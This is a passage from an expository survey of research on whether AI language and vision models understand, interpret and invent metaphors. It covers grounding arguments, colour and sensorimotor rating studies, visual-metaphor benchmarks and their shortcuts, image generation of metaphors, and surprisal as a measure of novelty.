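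## Whether understanding a metaphor requires experience

A reader has to know how frogs move to work out what an aunt's letters have in common with hopping frogs. Most people know this from watching frogs, and they know what it is like to leave the ground because they have jumped themselves. A model trained only on text has never watched a frog or jumped, so some researchers conclude that it can't understand such a metaphor, however well it answers questions about it.

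### The argument and where it can fail

Lakoff and Johnson (1980), in *The Metaphorical Structure of the Human Conceptual System*, argued that some concepts, such as up and down, in and out, and near and far, emerge directly from experience and are not metaphorical. If they are right, people understand "feeling down" partly because they have bodies that stand up and fall over.

Bender and Koller (2020) argue more generally in *Climbing towards NLU* that a model can't learn meaning from training text alone. They define meaning as a relation between the form of language (sounds or marks on a page) and something outside language, such as what a speaker wants to communicate, and the text contains only the form. In their thought experiment, two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages by cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns to predict the replies, and then impersonates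 one of them. It copes with small talk, but when a bear attacks the other person and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus can't help because it has never connected the word "stick" with actual sticks.

Bender and Koller tried a similar question about a bear on GPT-2, an early language model, and got a useless reply. Any current chatbot would give sensible advice, so the example no longer works as a prediction about conversation. A defender could answer that chatbots have read thousands of accounts of bears and sticks, while the octopus overheard only two people, but would then be conceding that enough text can make up for much missing experience.

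Applied to hopping frogs, the argument needs four claims:

1. People understand hopping through seeing it and doing it.
2. Text alone can't provide that understanding.
3. Understanding the metaphor requires it, and knowing facts about hopping is not enough.
4. The model has had nothing but text.

Few people would deny that experience is how we usually learn about hopping, though it doesn't follow that there is no other way.

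The claim about text is easier to attack. Abdou and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, found that the arrangement of colour words in text-only models partly matches the arrangement of colours in human perception. For the two to match, "orange" has to be closer to "red" than to "blue". Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, extended this kind of comparison to other senses. Bender and Koller could reply that a system might place every colour correctly relative to the others and still be unable to pick out red. This objection matters less for metaphor than for naming colours, because on Gentner's account an analogy carries over relations.

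Some philosophers deny that understanding requires experience. Inferentialists hold that a word's meaning depends on its role in inference, and *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) applies this view to language models. On this view, a model that infers from "it hopped" that the thing left the ground and landed again knows much of what "hop" means. But *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) points out that even inferentialism requires some interaction with the world.

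Models also probably learn from more than text. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that training on human feedback can give a model's internal states the right kind of causal connection to the world, and that images and a body are neither necessary nor sufficient for this. Most leading models now train on images too, so the original argument doesn't directly apply to them.

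### Colour-blind people, painters and GPT-3.5

Colour metaphors can be used to test the argument on people, since some people have much less experience of colour than others. Nadler, Guilbeault and colleagues compared adults with normal colour vision, colour-blind adults, painters and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 in *Statistical or Embodied?* (2025). According to Stanford's *Does AI interpret colors like we do?* (2025), more than 500 men with normal colour vision and more than 150 colour-blind men chose which of a dozen colours best and least matched various terms. Many terms, such as "sociology" or the invented word "smeex", have no standard colour. GPT-3.5 answered each question over 100 times.

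| Question | Most common human answer | GPT-3.5's most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Colour of "math" | Blue | Blue |
| Colour of "gricker" | Grey | Green |
| Opposite colour to "math" | Pink | Purple |

For each term, about 20–40% of people chose the same colour, compared with 8% for random choices. Colour-blind men gave much the same answers as other men. GPT-3.5 was consistent across runs, but its associations often differed from those of both groups. Spelling may explain some of the answers, since "gricker" begins like both "gray" and "green".

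The agreement between colour-blind men and other men counts against the simple form of the argument, which is that people need normal experience of a colour to share the associations behind a metaphor that uses it. It doesn't show that language alone is enough, because most colour-blind people see some colours, and even those who see none can tell light from dark. People blind from birth provide a stricter test, and the evidence about them is mixed. Abdou and colleagues cite studies in which blind people showed a striking grasp of which colours are similar and what colours objects have, but in another study blind people had much more trouble than sighted people sorting animals by colour.

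In AIhub's interview *Statistical or embodied?* (2026), Guilbeault argues that colour-blind people can't have relied on language statistics alone, because their answers would then have been closer to GPT-3.5's than to other people's. This assumes that GPT-3.5 learned as much from text as a person could. A later model, GPT-4, did better. In *Large Language Models Estimate Fine‐Grained Human Color–Concept Associations* (2026), Mukherjee, Mohapatra and colleagues found that its ratings of how well 71 colours fitted various concepts correlated strongly with people's. GPT-4's training included images, so we can't tell whether better use of text would have been enough.

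The painters' results support a weaker argument, that experience isn't necessary but helps people interpret metaphors with little precedent in language. The survey included new metaphors such as "it was a very pink party" and "the meeting made him burgundy". Neuroscience News' *Can AI Truly Grasp Colorful Metaphors Without Seeing Color?* reports that painters interpreted more of these correctly. In their abstract, Nadler and colleagues claim only that painters were more likely than the other groups to understand them by drawing on experience of colour. The abstract's claim is better evidence that experience changes how people interpret a metaphor than that it makes their interpretations more accurate. Painters have also read and talked about colour more than most people, so language could account for part of the difference.

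GPT-3.5 interpreted the pink party sensibly by listing pink's usual associations with happiness and love. It often failed to explain new metaphors coherently, and it also had trouble with opposites. Just after associating maths with blue, it chose purple as the opposite colour. Maths has no correct opposite colour, but purple is an odd choice because it is so close to blue. These failures fit the weaker argument, but they come from one old model, and it would be easy to ask a current one the same questions.

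### Ratings of senses and movements

Hopping depends more on movement than on colour, and text may contain less information about movement. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared people's ratings of about 4,442 words with ratings from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini. Some ratings, such as how exciting or pleasant a thing is, weren't tied to a particular sense. Others concerned the senses, such as how much people experience a flower by smelling it, or movements of body parts such as the legs.

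The table shows the number of rating types for which a model's agreement with individual people was not reliably lower than those people's agreement with each other.

| Ratings | GPT-4 | The other three models combined |
|---|---|---|
| Not tied to a sense | 7 of 7 | 9 of 21 |
| Senses | 4 of 6 | 0 of 18 |
| Movement | 2 of 5 | 0 of 15 |

Xu and colleagues suggest that people may write about movement less often, or that ideas of movement depend more on having a body. Either explanation would make hopping harder to learn from text than the unpleasantness of a crowded gym. But the ratings are quite an indirect measure, because the models kept replying that they had no body and the researchers instead asked how much human beings experience each thing. Someone who knows that hopping involves the legs may also not know what a hop looks like.

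A model can also learn to give better ratings without any new sensory input. In *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on human sensorimotor ratings of words. On words outside the training set, the correlation between its pattern of ratings and people's rose from 0.192 to 0.724. Training on Dutch ratings raised the English figure to 0.577, so the model had learned more than the ratings of particular English words. Training on questions and answers about the senses improved its ratings much less. The model had learned from people's reports of their experience, but how much its ratings improved depended heavily on the format of the training data.

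Text may contain more information about action than the ratings suggest. *Alignment among Language, Vision and Action Representations* (2026) compared text-only models with a system that had learned to follow instructions by acting. The system's internal representations matched those of the text-only models almost as well as different language models' representations match each other. This suggests that text can convey which actions are alike, though perhaps not the details of how each is performed.

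### Whether images closed the gap

GPT-4's ratings improved most over GPT-3.5's where the ratings were strongly connected with vision, and Xu and colleagues found a similar but weaker pattern for Gemini and PaLM. They treat this as a sign that training on images helped. But GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in many other ways, and Gemini, which was also trained on images, contributed nothing to the last two rows of the table.

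Other ratings don't show a consistent benefit from additional kinds of input. Lee, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings*, found that GPT-4's visual ratings correlated with people's at 0.690, about the same as between two groups of people (0.696). For GPT-4o, which also handles sound and video, the correlation was only 0.439.

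A fairer comparison is between a text-only model and the same model after further training on images. *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison using 1,400 multiple-choice questions about the senses, all written in words. One question was whether frying or steaming fish is louder, and another was which way the number 7 opens after it is rotated 45 degrees.

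| Text-only model | Score | Score of its image-trained version |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 38.25% | 41.64% |
| Mistral-7B | 42.96% | 45.64% |
| Qwen2-7B | 49.36% | 51.00% |
| Qwen2-72B | 62.32% | 63.89% |

The average gain was 2.32 points, which is small compared with the gap between the models and humans. Humans scored 86%, while the best model overall, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 69%.

Missing experience doesn't explain this gap very well. Claude scored 91.6% on questions about sound, touch, taste and smell, where people scored 88%, but 60% on visual questions, where people scored 85%. If models failed mainly because they lacked the relevant sense, taste and smell should have been the hardest subjects. The hardest questions were instead about the shapes of symbols, positions of the body, and folding or turning things, so the trouble may be with spatial reasoning. All these models are now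 old, and reasoning models may do much better.

Singh, He and Linzen (2026), in *A Failure of Imagination*, offer an explanation for why images helped so little. They wrote short programs that draw rectangles and trapeziums line by line, with the lines in random order, and asked models to count each kind of shape. Image-trained versions of Qwen 2.5 and Mistral did well when shown the drawing, but no better than their text-only counterparts when shown only the program. Singh and colleagues call this weak multimodality, in which a model can answer questions about pictures but doesn't use what it learned from them when it reads text.

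They then trained a model to form, from the program alone, the internal representations it would have formed from the drawing. This training included no counting questions, yet the model got better at counting from text, even for drawings more complicated than those it had trained on. In these matched comparisons, training on images has done little to close the gap, though this seems to be at least partly due to the usual training method. Nobody has yet shown that the new method helps with metaphors.

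### What a model could learn of hopping from text

A model can learn from text that a frog pushes off with its legs, leaves the ground, lands somewhere else and may jump again. This is enough to infer that splashes compared to frogs come down a little way off, and to reject the same comparison for snow. Writers are less likely to mention what every reader has seen, such as how a frog sits still between jumps. A test would have to depend on details like this to reveal a difference due to experience.

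Suppose three people describe a slow queue. One says it moved like a frog, another like a dropped ball, and the third like a snail. The solver has to match each comparison to a record of how many metres the queue moved in each of eight minutes.

| Comparison | Metres moved each minute |
|---|---|
| Frog | 0, 0, 4, 0, 0, 4, 0, 0 |
| Dropped ball | 4, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Snail | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 |

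Frogs and balls are both associated with words like "jump" and "bounce", so word association does little to distinguish the first two records. The solver needs to know that a frog rests between jumps, while a ball rebounds at once and loses height each time. A current model might well know this from text. If so, the designer could test finer distinctions, such as between recordings of frogs and toads.

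The most informative comparison would be between a text-only model and its image-trained version. If only the image-trained version could match the written records, its training on images would probably be the reason. If that version failed when given the numbers but succeeded when given a graph of them, it would have the weakness that Singh and colleagues found.

A model's answers could never show whether it has any sense of what jumping feels like. But someone who has never been able to jump can understand the child's remark about the rain from having watched frogs, so understanding the remark doesn't always require knowing that feeling.

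## Metaphors in pictures

An advertiser can compare smoking to shooting without words by showing a cigarette whose shadow is shaped like a handgun. In this visual metaphor, the cigarette is the target, the gun is the source, and the intended meaning is that smoking kills.

A model that describes a picture of a cigarette casting a gun-shaped shadow as "a cigarette, a shadow, a handgun" has named everything in it without interpreting it. The same list could describe a still from a crime film. A viewer who understands the picture recognizes that the shadow's shape is deliberate, that the picture is about cigarettes and not guns, and that the gun's deadliness applies to cigarettes but its noise and metal do not. The target of a metaphor is harder to identify in a picture than in a sentence. Kundu, Shekhar and Bhattacharyya (2025) point out in *Looking Beyond the Pixels* that a picture has no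 grammar to mark the target, so viewers rely on composition, emphasis and what they already know.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Blending Concepts*, distinguish three ways a picture can combine the two things a metaphor compares. Juxtaposition shows them separately, like a car beside a cheetah. Fusion merges them into one impossible object, such as a globe made of ice cream. Replacement leaves one of them out, as when a tree grows from a lamp in place of the bulb, and the viewer has to infer the bulb from the lamp.

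### Tests that ask what a picture means

*MetaCLUE* (Akula, Driscoll and colleagues, 2022) is an early test built from 8,480 adverts. Five people looked at each advert, and a majority found a metaphor in 5,061. Annotators then put the metaphors into sentences such as "Killing trees is as harmful as killing wildlife".

In one task, a model had to choose which of 50 sentences matched an advert. CLIP, which scores how well a text fits an image, was right 77% of the time when the wrong sentences came from other adverts. Much of that accuracy could have come from matching objects to words, such as trees in an advert to a sentence about trees, regardless of what the sentence claimed. When the wrong sentences differed from the right one only in the target, CLIP's accuracy fell to 52%, and when they differed only in the source, it fell to 40%. Given just two sentences, the right one and a version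 with source and target swapped, CLIP was right 43% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

After further training on the adverts, Google's model PaLI correctly answered only 19.9% of open questions about the metaphors, and 12.8% of those that asked for the source. An answer had to match an annotator's wording exactly to count as correct. Akula and colleagues give no human score on these questions. The models are now mainly of historical interest.

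Kundu and colleagues made a newer test, ImageMet, with 350 images for testing and 2,177 computer-generated ones for training and validation. In one task, a model writes a caption in the form "The food is as costly as jewellery", and a program compares it with the annotators' caption. In the other, the model answers multiple-choice questions about the target, the source and the quality they share. In the table, caption similarity runs from 0 to 100, and the other columns give the percentage of correct answers.

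| Solver | Caption similarity | Target | Source | Shared quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 59.5 | 46 | 45 | 45 |
| The same model, trained on ImageMet | 62.3 | 51 | 45 | 53 |
| GPT-4o | 59.5 | 67 | 56 | 67 |
| GPT-4o with worked examples and guided steps | 70.1 | 75 | 62 | 74 |
| Human expert | 68.2 | 93 | 92 | 90 |

The best version of GPT-4o beat the human expert on caption similarity but scored far lower on the questions. The questions deserve more weight because a correct caption loses marks for unusual wording, and no automatic measure correlated above 0.57 with people's judgments of the captions' meaning. When two people judged captions for 100 of the images, the expert's captured the intended meaning most often.

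The models' scores on the questions are also less impressive than they look. The options for the target and source questions are always the target, the source and the shared quality, such as "food", "jewellery" and "cost". A solver who sees that cost is a quality can rule it out and score about 50% by guessing between the other two. Qwen2-VL did no better than this on the source questions even after training, and GPT-4o without help did only slightly better. The human scores come from one linguistics expert, though, so ordinary viewers might do worse.

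In *Hummus* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the picture needs a caption to complete the joke. An expert annotated 1,000 pairs, each a *New Yorker* cartoon and a reader-submitted caption, and found 558 whose humour depended on a metaphor and 382 whose humour didn't. The researchers discarded the rest. The table compares the best of six models, including GPT-4o, with a second expert who annotated 300 of the pairs. Scores measure agreement with the first expert, from 0 to 1.

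| Task | Best model | Second expert |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether the joke uses a metaphor | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Name the source and target | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Mark the relevant part of the cartoon | 0.25 | 0.73 |
| Mark the relevant words of the caption | 0.47 | 0.65 |

Random answers would score 0.50 on the first task, so the models did little better than chance at identifying which jokes used a metaphor, and they mostly answered yes. The experts didn't fully agree, partly because some cartoons can be read in two ways. One shows a cat in a conference room who wants to end a meeting and go back to staring out of the window. It could be about animals that behave like people or about managers who behave like cats.

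In *MetaphorStar*, Zhang, Niu and Li (2026) tried to train the ability directly. They had GPT-4.1 write 14,099 true-or-false statements about images from an earlier collection, II-Bench. (They count 1,434 images, but their breakdown adds up to 1,222, the size that the survey *When Continue Learning Meets Multimodal Large Language Model* (2025) gives for II-Bench.) They used these statements to train versions of Qwen2.5-VL by reinforcement learning. The model responds to each question five times, each time describing the image and analysing its implications before answering. Half of the reward is for a correct answer and half for following the format. Training makes the responses that earn more than the group's average more likely.

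| Model | True or false | Multiple choice | Open answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B before training | 56% | 62% | 3.08 |
| MetaphorStar-32B | 74% | 78% | 3.94 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 58% | 76% | 3.82 |

The training clearly raised the scores, but the lead over Gemini is small. Each test has only 50 images, so the lead in the multiple-choice column is a single question. One model scored 0% in the true-or-false column, which would be almost impossible if each of the 492 statements counted separately, so apparently an image counts as correct only if the model judges all of its roughly ten statements correctly. If mistakes are independent, 74% then means getting about 97% of the statements right, and 58% means about 95%.

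GPT-4.1 wrote the statements for both training and testing, so a model could have learned how GPT-4.1 words a false one. When Zhang and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter version on more of the statements, its true-or-false score rose from 70% to 84%, but its multiple-choice score stayed at 74%. The open answers are even weaker evidence, because GPT-4o marked them and seems to have rewarded length. A version first trained to imitate another model's written reasoning scored 3.66 on open answers, against 3.22 for the version without this step, although it scored only 28% on multiple choice. Zhang and colleagues attribute the higher mark to GPT-4o wrongly scoring long answers as thoughtful. They report no human scores.

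### How to answer without interpreting the picture

If an anti-smoking advert has "Smoking kills" printed across the bottom, a model can give the metaphor's meaning from the slogan alone. Models can take this shortcut on MetaCLUE because its adverts contain text and logos, and in some of them the text supplies the metaphor's source or target. Kundu and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving out metaphors that depend on words.

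In Hummus, the caption can also lead a model to the wrong answer. One cartoon shows an alien spaceship shaped like a vacuum cleaner, with a caption about life being unable to exist in a vacuum. The expert recorded the metaphor as the spaceship being a vacuum cleaner. All the models except GPT-4o answered "life is a vacuum", which they could have taken from the caption alone.

Conventional symbols are another possible shortcut. Someone who knows that a dove stands for peace can interpret a picture of a dove by remembering that convention, much as a reader can look up the figurative sense of "shark". Kundu and colleagues found their test images by searching for terms such as "metaphor" and "symbolism", so some of the images may depend on such symbols.

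*A Computational Approach to Visual Metonymy* (Ghosh, Liu and Jiang, 2026) offers some evidence that recognised symbols make pictures easier for models to interpret. Metonymy suggests a thing through something closely connected with it, as a brush and canvas suggest an artist, whereas metaphor connects two different domains. On 2,000 multiple-choice questions about metonymic pictures, the best model scored 65.9% and people scored 86.9%. In a sample of 250 answers, models were right 76.3% of the time when the picture used a recognised symbol, but only 54.5% when it used objects from a typical setting, such as a projector and a whiteboard for teaching. People also did better with symbols, scoring 92.1% compared with 75.2% for typical settings. A projector could equally suggest a business meeting, so part of the difference comes from the pictures' ambiguity.

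It may also be possible to guess the answer from the options alone. Anyone asked to choose among "food", "jewellery" and "cost" as the source of a metaphor can guess "jewellery", because people often compare expensive things to jewellery. A true-or-false statement that a picture recommends smoking for good health is easy to reject without seeing the picture.

### Taking the picture away

The simplest way to find out how well a model can answer from the options and other text alone is to ask the same questions without the image. Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) did this in *Seeing without Looking* with three general vision tests, none of them about metaphor. In one, POPE, the model has to say whether a particular object is in a photograph. Qwen3-VL-32B got 96% right with the photographs and 50% without them, the same as guessing, so it evidently needed the photographs.

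The model needed surprisingly little of each photograph, however. It still got 81% right with three quarters of each one blacked out. In another experiment, the researchers used only photographs that contained the object and blacked it out along its exact outline. The model still said the object was there 90% of the time. It could have recognised the silhouette, but that can't explain why it still said yes 35% of the time when the researchers replaced the object with something unrelated. LLaVA-1.5-7B did so 63% of the time. The models may have relied on the surroundings, since a street scene makes a car likely whether or not there is one.

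Models can answer more of the questions on other visual tests without the images. *MIRAGE* (2026) reports that leading models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy. This ratio of accuracy without the images to accuracy with them has to be compared with the ratio that guessing would give. For Qwen on POPE it is 50 ÷ 96, or 52%, although the model was only guessing without the images. On a test with four options and a normal score of 90%, guessing would give just 28%. In *HumanVQA* (2026), models scored 49–60% without the images and 57–94% with them. The paper then repeats part of its analysis on only the questions each model had missed without the image. Johnson and colleagues had done something similar with word analogies, and this step would be easy to add to a metaphor test.

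None of the four metaphor tests seems to include a run with the image removed. Hummus comes closest, because Tong and colleagues gave the captions alone to a program that detects metaphors in text. It identified the metaphorical jokes with 53% accuracy, close to guessing, so metaphorical wording in the captions isn't enough to identify them. But the program only looks for metaphorical words. A large language model might guess from a caption what the cartoon shows, and nobody has reported testing this.

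Even a test that passes this control could have the problem that Lan and colleagues found. Without the picture, a model can't identify the advert's subject as cigarettes, so it fails. With the picture, it recognises a cigarette and answers that smoking kills, which is the message of most adverts about cigarettes now, without using the gun-shaped shadow. To check for this, a designer could give the cigarette an ordinary shadow and ask again, with "no metaphor" as an option, or give it a shadow with an unexpected shape, such as a dog's lead, so that the usual message is wrong. *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) uses pictures that contradict common expectations in this way, though not metaphors in particular, and reports that current models still struggle with them.

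Some newer metaphor tests reduce the effect of guessing by requiring several right answers. *M3R-Bench* (2026) uses 1,000 pairs of images and texts, and counts an item as fully correct only if the model detects the metaphor and identifies its target, source and sentiment. It also scores the model's account of the evidence in the image and text. *MetaphorVU* (2026) extends such tests to video. Even when several answers are required, a model could still take them all from a slogan that states them.

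### Drawing a metaphor

A model that generates images has to specify details that a caption can leave vague. In 2022, Akula and colleagues asked people to choose between real adverts and images that Google's Imagen had made to convey the same metaphors. People preferred the real adverts about 88% of the time. Further training on adverts improved another model, Stable Diffusion, on two standard automatic measures, but people liked its images slightly less than before.

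To find where such images go wrong, Chen and colleagues collected 1,500 visual metaphors from Pinterest and wrote two prompts for each. The short prompt names the source and target, hints at how to combine them and states the meaning. The detailed prompt describes what the finished picture should look like. Because even the short prompt supplies the comparison, the test covers drawing a metaphor but not inventing one.

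Eleven image models generated pictures from the prompts, and a vision-language model, Qwen3.5-27B, answered multiple-choice questions about each picture. The questions cover whether the source and target are both recognisable, whether the picture combines them in the intended way (juxtaposition, fusion or replacement), whether each part of the source corresponds to the right part of the target, and whether the picture conveys the meaning. In the table, the first percentage in each cell is for the short prompts and the second is for the detailed ones.

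| Model | Both concepts recognisable | Intended combination | Parts correspond | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 1.5 | 93.6 → 89.6 | 78.1 → 72.9 | 76.5 → 90.6 | 97.6 → 96.6 |
| FLUX.2-dev | 88.6 → 89.4 | 63.7 → 70.3 | 63.9 → 88.9 | 92.1 → 96.4 |
| OmniGen2 | 74.8 → 82.6 | 48.1 → 59.9 | 49.1 → 75.3 | 77.1 → 93.2 |

With short prompts, the models were much better at drawing both concepts than at combining them or making their parts correspond. Replacement was the hardest combination. Across all eleven models, 18.9% of the pictures that should have used it did so, compared with 67.9% for fusion and 69.2% for juxtaposition. When one concept should have been absent, models usually drew both, possibly because the prompt names both and image models learn to draw what a prompt names.

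Comparing the results from short and detailed prompts helps to separate planning a picture from drawing it. Chen and colleagues conclude that the strongest models can already work out how to compose a metaphor, since GPT Image 1.5's overall score rose by only 3.1 points with the detailed prompts. But its score for corresponding parts rose by 14 points, and falls in the other columns kept the overall gain small. All three models in the table could draw most of the correspondences when the prompt spelled them out. Much of their trouble with the short prompts was therefore in deciding what to draw.

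Their choices were not necessarily bad. The questions are based on the original image and its detailed description, so a model can lose marks for a different but sensible correspondence. When prompted for a cigarette with a gun-shaped shadow, three models fused the cigarette and the gun into one object. This doesn't match the prompt, but the picture could still convey that smoking kills. Other failures were more serious. When prompted for a claw machine full of business professionals, Z-Image filled the machine with ordinary toy balls, which left no metaphor to interpret.

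The high scores for meaning are hard to believe. GPT Image 1.5's pictures supposedly conveyed the meaning more often than they made both concepts recognisable. Qwen may have been able to pick the likeliest meaning from the options. It also answered the question about meaning together with those about the source and target, whose options contain strong hints. Chen and colleagues asked about corresponding parts separately for this reason, but they don't report how Qwen answers the questions without a picture. The test of drawing needs this no-image control as much as the tests of interpretation do.

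Qwen's judgments are least reliable where the image models did worst. On 200 images that people also judged, its agreement with them was 88% on whether the concepts were recognisable, 84% on meaning, 76% on corresponding parts and 71% on the type of combination, on a measure where guessing gives 50%. Some of the apparent failures to combine two concepts may therefore be Qwen's mistakes. *Simile Understanding in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) uses a simpler check, running an object detector to see whether the source of a simile appears in the image. The result is less open to dispute, but detecting a frog in a picture of rain doesn't show whether the picture compares the two.

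### Failures to see and failures to interpret

A model can misread the cigarette picture because it mistakes the shadow for a smudge, or because it recognises the gun but doesn't connect it to smoking. On the grid puzzles, many of the wrong answers came from misperceiving the images. For metaphors, the evidence so far suggests that interpretation is the bigger problem.

The best evidence comes from Hummus. Tong and colleagues replaced the cartoons with short written descriptions, such as one of a couple in bed looking at a car that has crashed into their home. If the models had mainly failed to recognize what was in the cartoons, the descriptions should have helped a lot. Instead, the three models tested did about as well as before on nearly every task. Tong and colleagues take this to mean that the models make poor use of the images. But if a model given a description of the car still can't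 connect it with the couple's relationship, better image recognition won't solve the problem. A short description can leave out an important detail, however, so the experiment doesn't rule out recognition failures on particular cartoons.

The models' mistakes in ImageMet fit this explanation. They sometimes found both concepts but reversed them, or took a syringe literally when it stood for addiction. In both cases they had recognised the object. They also failed when a picture only hinted at one of the concepts, though it is harder to say whether they missed the hint or couldn't interpret it. Lan and colleagues' results make it plausible that they missed the hint, since a model that relies on the general scene could easily overlook the shape of a shadow.

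Researchers could separate the two by asking about the same metaphor under several conditions.

| What the model gets | What a right answer would suggest |
|---|---|
| The question and options only | The wording gives the answer away |
| The cigarette with an ordinary shadow, where "no metaphor" is right | The model doesn't just give the usual message about cigarettes |
| A written description that mentions the gun-shaped shadow | The model can interpret the comparison once it knows what is there |
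| The original picture | The model can both see and interpret it, if it also passes the two checks on shortcuts |

If a model succeeds with the description but fails with the picture, the problem is probably perception. If it fails with both but can describe the shadow as looking like a gun, the problem is interpretation. The answer may well differ for current models, because those that Kundu, Tong and their colleagues tested date from 2024 or earlier.

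## Inventing new metaphors

When Chen and colleagues tested image models, even their short prompts specified which two things to compare. Inventing a comparison is in one respect easier than drawing or explaining one, though it seems harder. An explanation can be wrong, but almost any two nouns joined by "is a" make some kind of metaphor, and readers are good at finding a meaning in it.

### Metaphors made at random

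*Game of Tropes* (Veale, 2015) compared two programs that posted metaphors on Twitter. MetaphorMinute filled a template with more or less random words, as in "a flatfoot is a houseboat: hippy and revisional". MetaphorMagnet, Veale's own program, used databases of what people commonly say and believe. One of its posts contrasted freedom as a detailed recipe with freedom as a vague dream. Paid raters judged 60 posts from each program without knowing that programs had written them.

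| | Random words | Databases |
|---|---|---|
| Rated medium-high or very high for comprehensibility | 54% | 75% |
| Rated very high for novelty | 63% | 50% |
| Posts whose missing words most raters could restore | 0% | 78% |

For the last row, Veale removed the two descriptive words, such as "hippy" and "revisional", and asked raters to pick the right pair from five. With 84% of the random posts, at most a quarter of raters succeeded, which is about what guessing would give. Raters had found the random metaphors fairly comprehensible but couldn't say what they meant. The result for MetaphorMagnet is less impressive than it looks, because raters could match "detailed" with "recipe" and "vague" with "dream" without considering freedom at all.

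Readers also find more meaning in a metaphor when they believe someone intended it. In *Authorial intentions and metaphor comprehension*, Gibbs, Kushner and Mills (1991) found that people judged metaphors more meaningful when told that a poet rather than a computer had written them.

Researchers should therefore test a model that offers a new metaphor much as they would test the child who calls rain "frogs". If the model writes that a committee is a compost heap, they can ask it to explain the comparison (perhaps rejected proposals break down and feed later ones), extend it by saying what turning the heap corresponds to, and reject bad alternatives such as "a committee is a houseboat".

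None of these checks is foolproof. A fluent writer could defend the houseboat by saying that the members are stuck on board together and going nowhere. *A new Turing test* (Massey, 2021) argues that a computer can't tell metaphor from nonsense and proposes this as a test of machines. But Massey also describes learning to experience one Italian poem alternately as real poetry and as silly nonsense, so people don't always draw the line in the same place. Researchers would need to find out which pairings most people reject before marking a model wrong. They could also show the metaphor to other readers without the model's explanation and see whether those readers explain it similarly.

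### Surprisal as a measure of novelty

Researchers usually measure a metaphor's novelty by asking people. Do Dinh and colleagues showed raters four sentences at a time, each with a metaphorical word, and had them choose the most novel and the most conventional. They used these choices to calculate scores between −1 and +1 for 15,155 words in fiction, news, academic writing and conversation. Only 353 words reached 0.5, their threshold for a novel metaphor. Reimann and Scheffler instead counted a metaphor as novel if its meaning was missing from the dictionary. The two methods often give different results. For example, in a sentence about resistance that "would come in crests", "crests" scored 0.38, below the threshold, but the dictionary method counted it as novel.

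A language model offers a cheaper measure, called surprisal:

surprisal = −log *p*(word | context).

Here *p* is the probability the model assigns to a word given the words before it. The table uses made-up probabilities and natural logarithms.

| Word after "Time is a" | Probability | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| river | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| thief | 0.1 | 2.30 |
| dumbwaiter | 0.0001 | 9.21 |
| tonsil | 0.0001 | 9.21 |

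Each halving of the probability adds 0.69 to the score. As metaphors for time, "dumbwaiter" and "tonsil" get the same score, although a dumbwaiter, which carries things between floors out of sight, could be the start of an interesting metaphor and a tonsil probably couldn't. Pedinotti and colleagues found this problem in BERT, which tended to give novel metaphors lower probabilities than conventional ones but didn't clearly separate the novel ones from nonsense.

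Momen, Sitter and colleagues (2026), in *Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty Judgments*, calculated surprisal with 16 versions of GPT-2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The highest correlation with Do Dinh's ratings was 0.42, or 0.50 when the model was also given the rest of the sentence. Even at 0.50, surprisal explains only about a quarter of the variation in ratings.

Larger models did worse on this natural text but better on sentences that researchers had written in pairs. In one pair, "my spirits sank" is the conventional metaphor and "my prediction sank" is the novel one. The smallest GPT-2 gave "sank" a surprisal of 4.36 in the first sentence (a probability of about 1 in 78) and 10.28 in the second (about 1 in 29,000). The next table shows how often a randomly chosen novel metaphor had higher surprisal than a randomly chosen conventional one, where guessing would give 50%.

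| Model | Natural text | Sentences written in pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, smallest | 81.9% | 63.8% |
| GPT-2, largest | 78.3% | 70.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 79.9% | 68.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters | 73.5% | 75.2% |

A second artificial set, which GPT-4o wrote, showed nearly the same upward trend. Momen and colleagues suspect that word frequency explains the difference. In natural text, raters tend to score rare words as more novel. Larger models are better than people at predicting rare words, so their surprisal may follow the ratings less closely. In the written pairs, both sentences use the same metaphorical word, so only the context can make one more surprising, and larger models use context better.

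Momen and Zarrieß (2026), in *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty*, compared how well word rarity and surprisal track novelty ratings in the natural text. A word's rarity in general English correlated with its novelty rating at 0.66. Surprisal did worse in all eight sizes of Pythia, a family of models released with copies saved during training. In the smallest Pythia, the correlation between surprisal and novelty peaked at 0.62 after 128 training steps, then fell to about 0.45. At the peak, surprisal correlated at 0.95 with the rarity of words in the training data, so the model seems to have matched the ratings best when it had learned little more than which words are common.

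Word frequency predicts these ratings well, but it can't be what makes a metaphor new. "Sank" is equally common whether it describes spirits or predictions, and by frequency alone "rain is hopping frogs" would seem ordinary, since all four words are common. Raters who had to compare four unrelated sentences may partly have been picking out the strangest word. Rare words may also have helped make Veale's random metaphors seem novel. To measure how novel a pairing of words is, researchers need to compare metaphors whose words are about equally common.

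### Rating single metaphors by models and people

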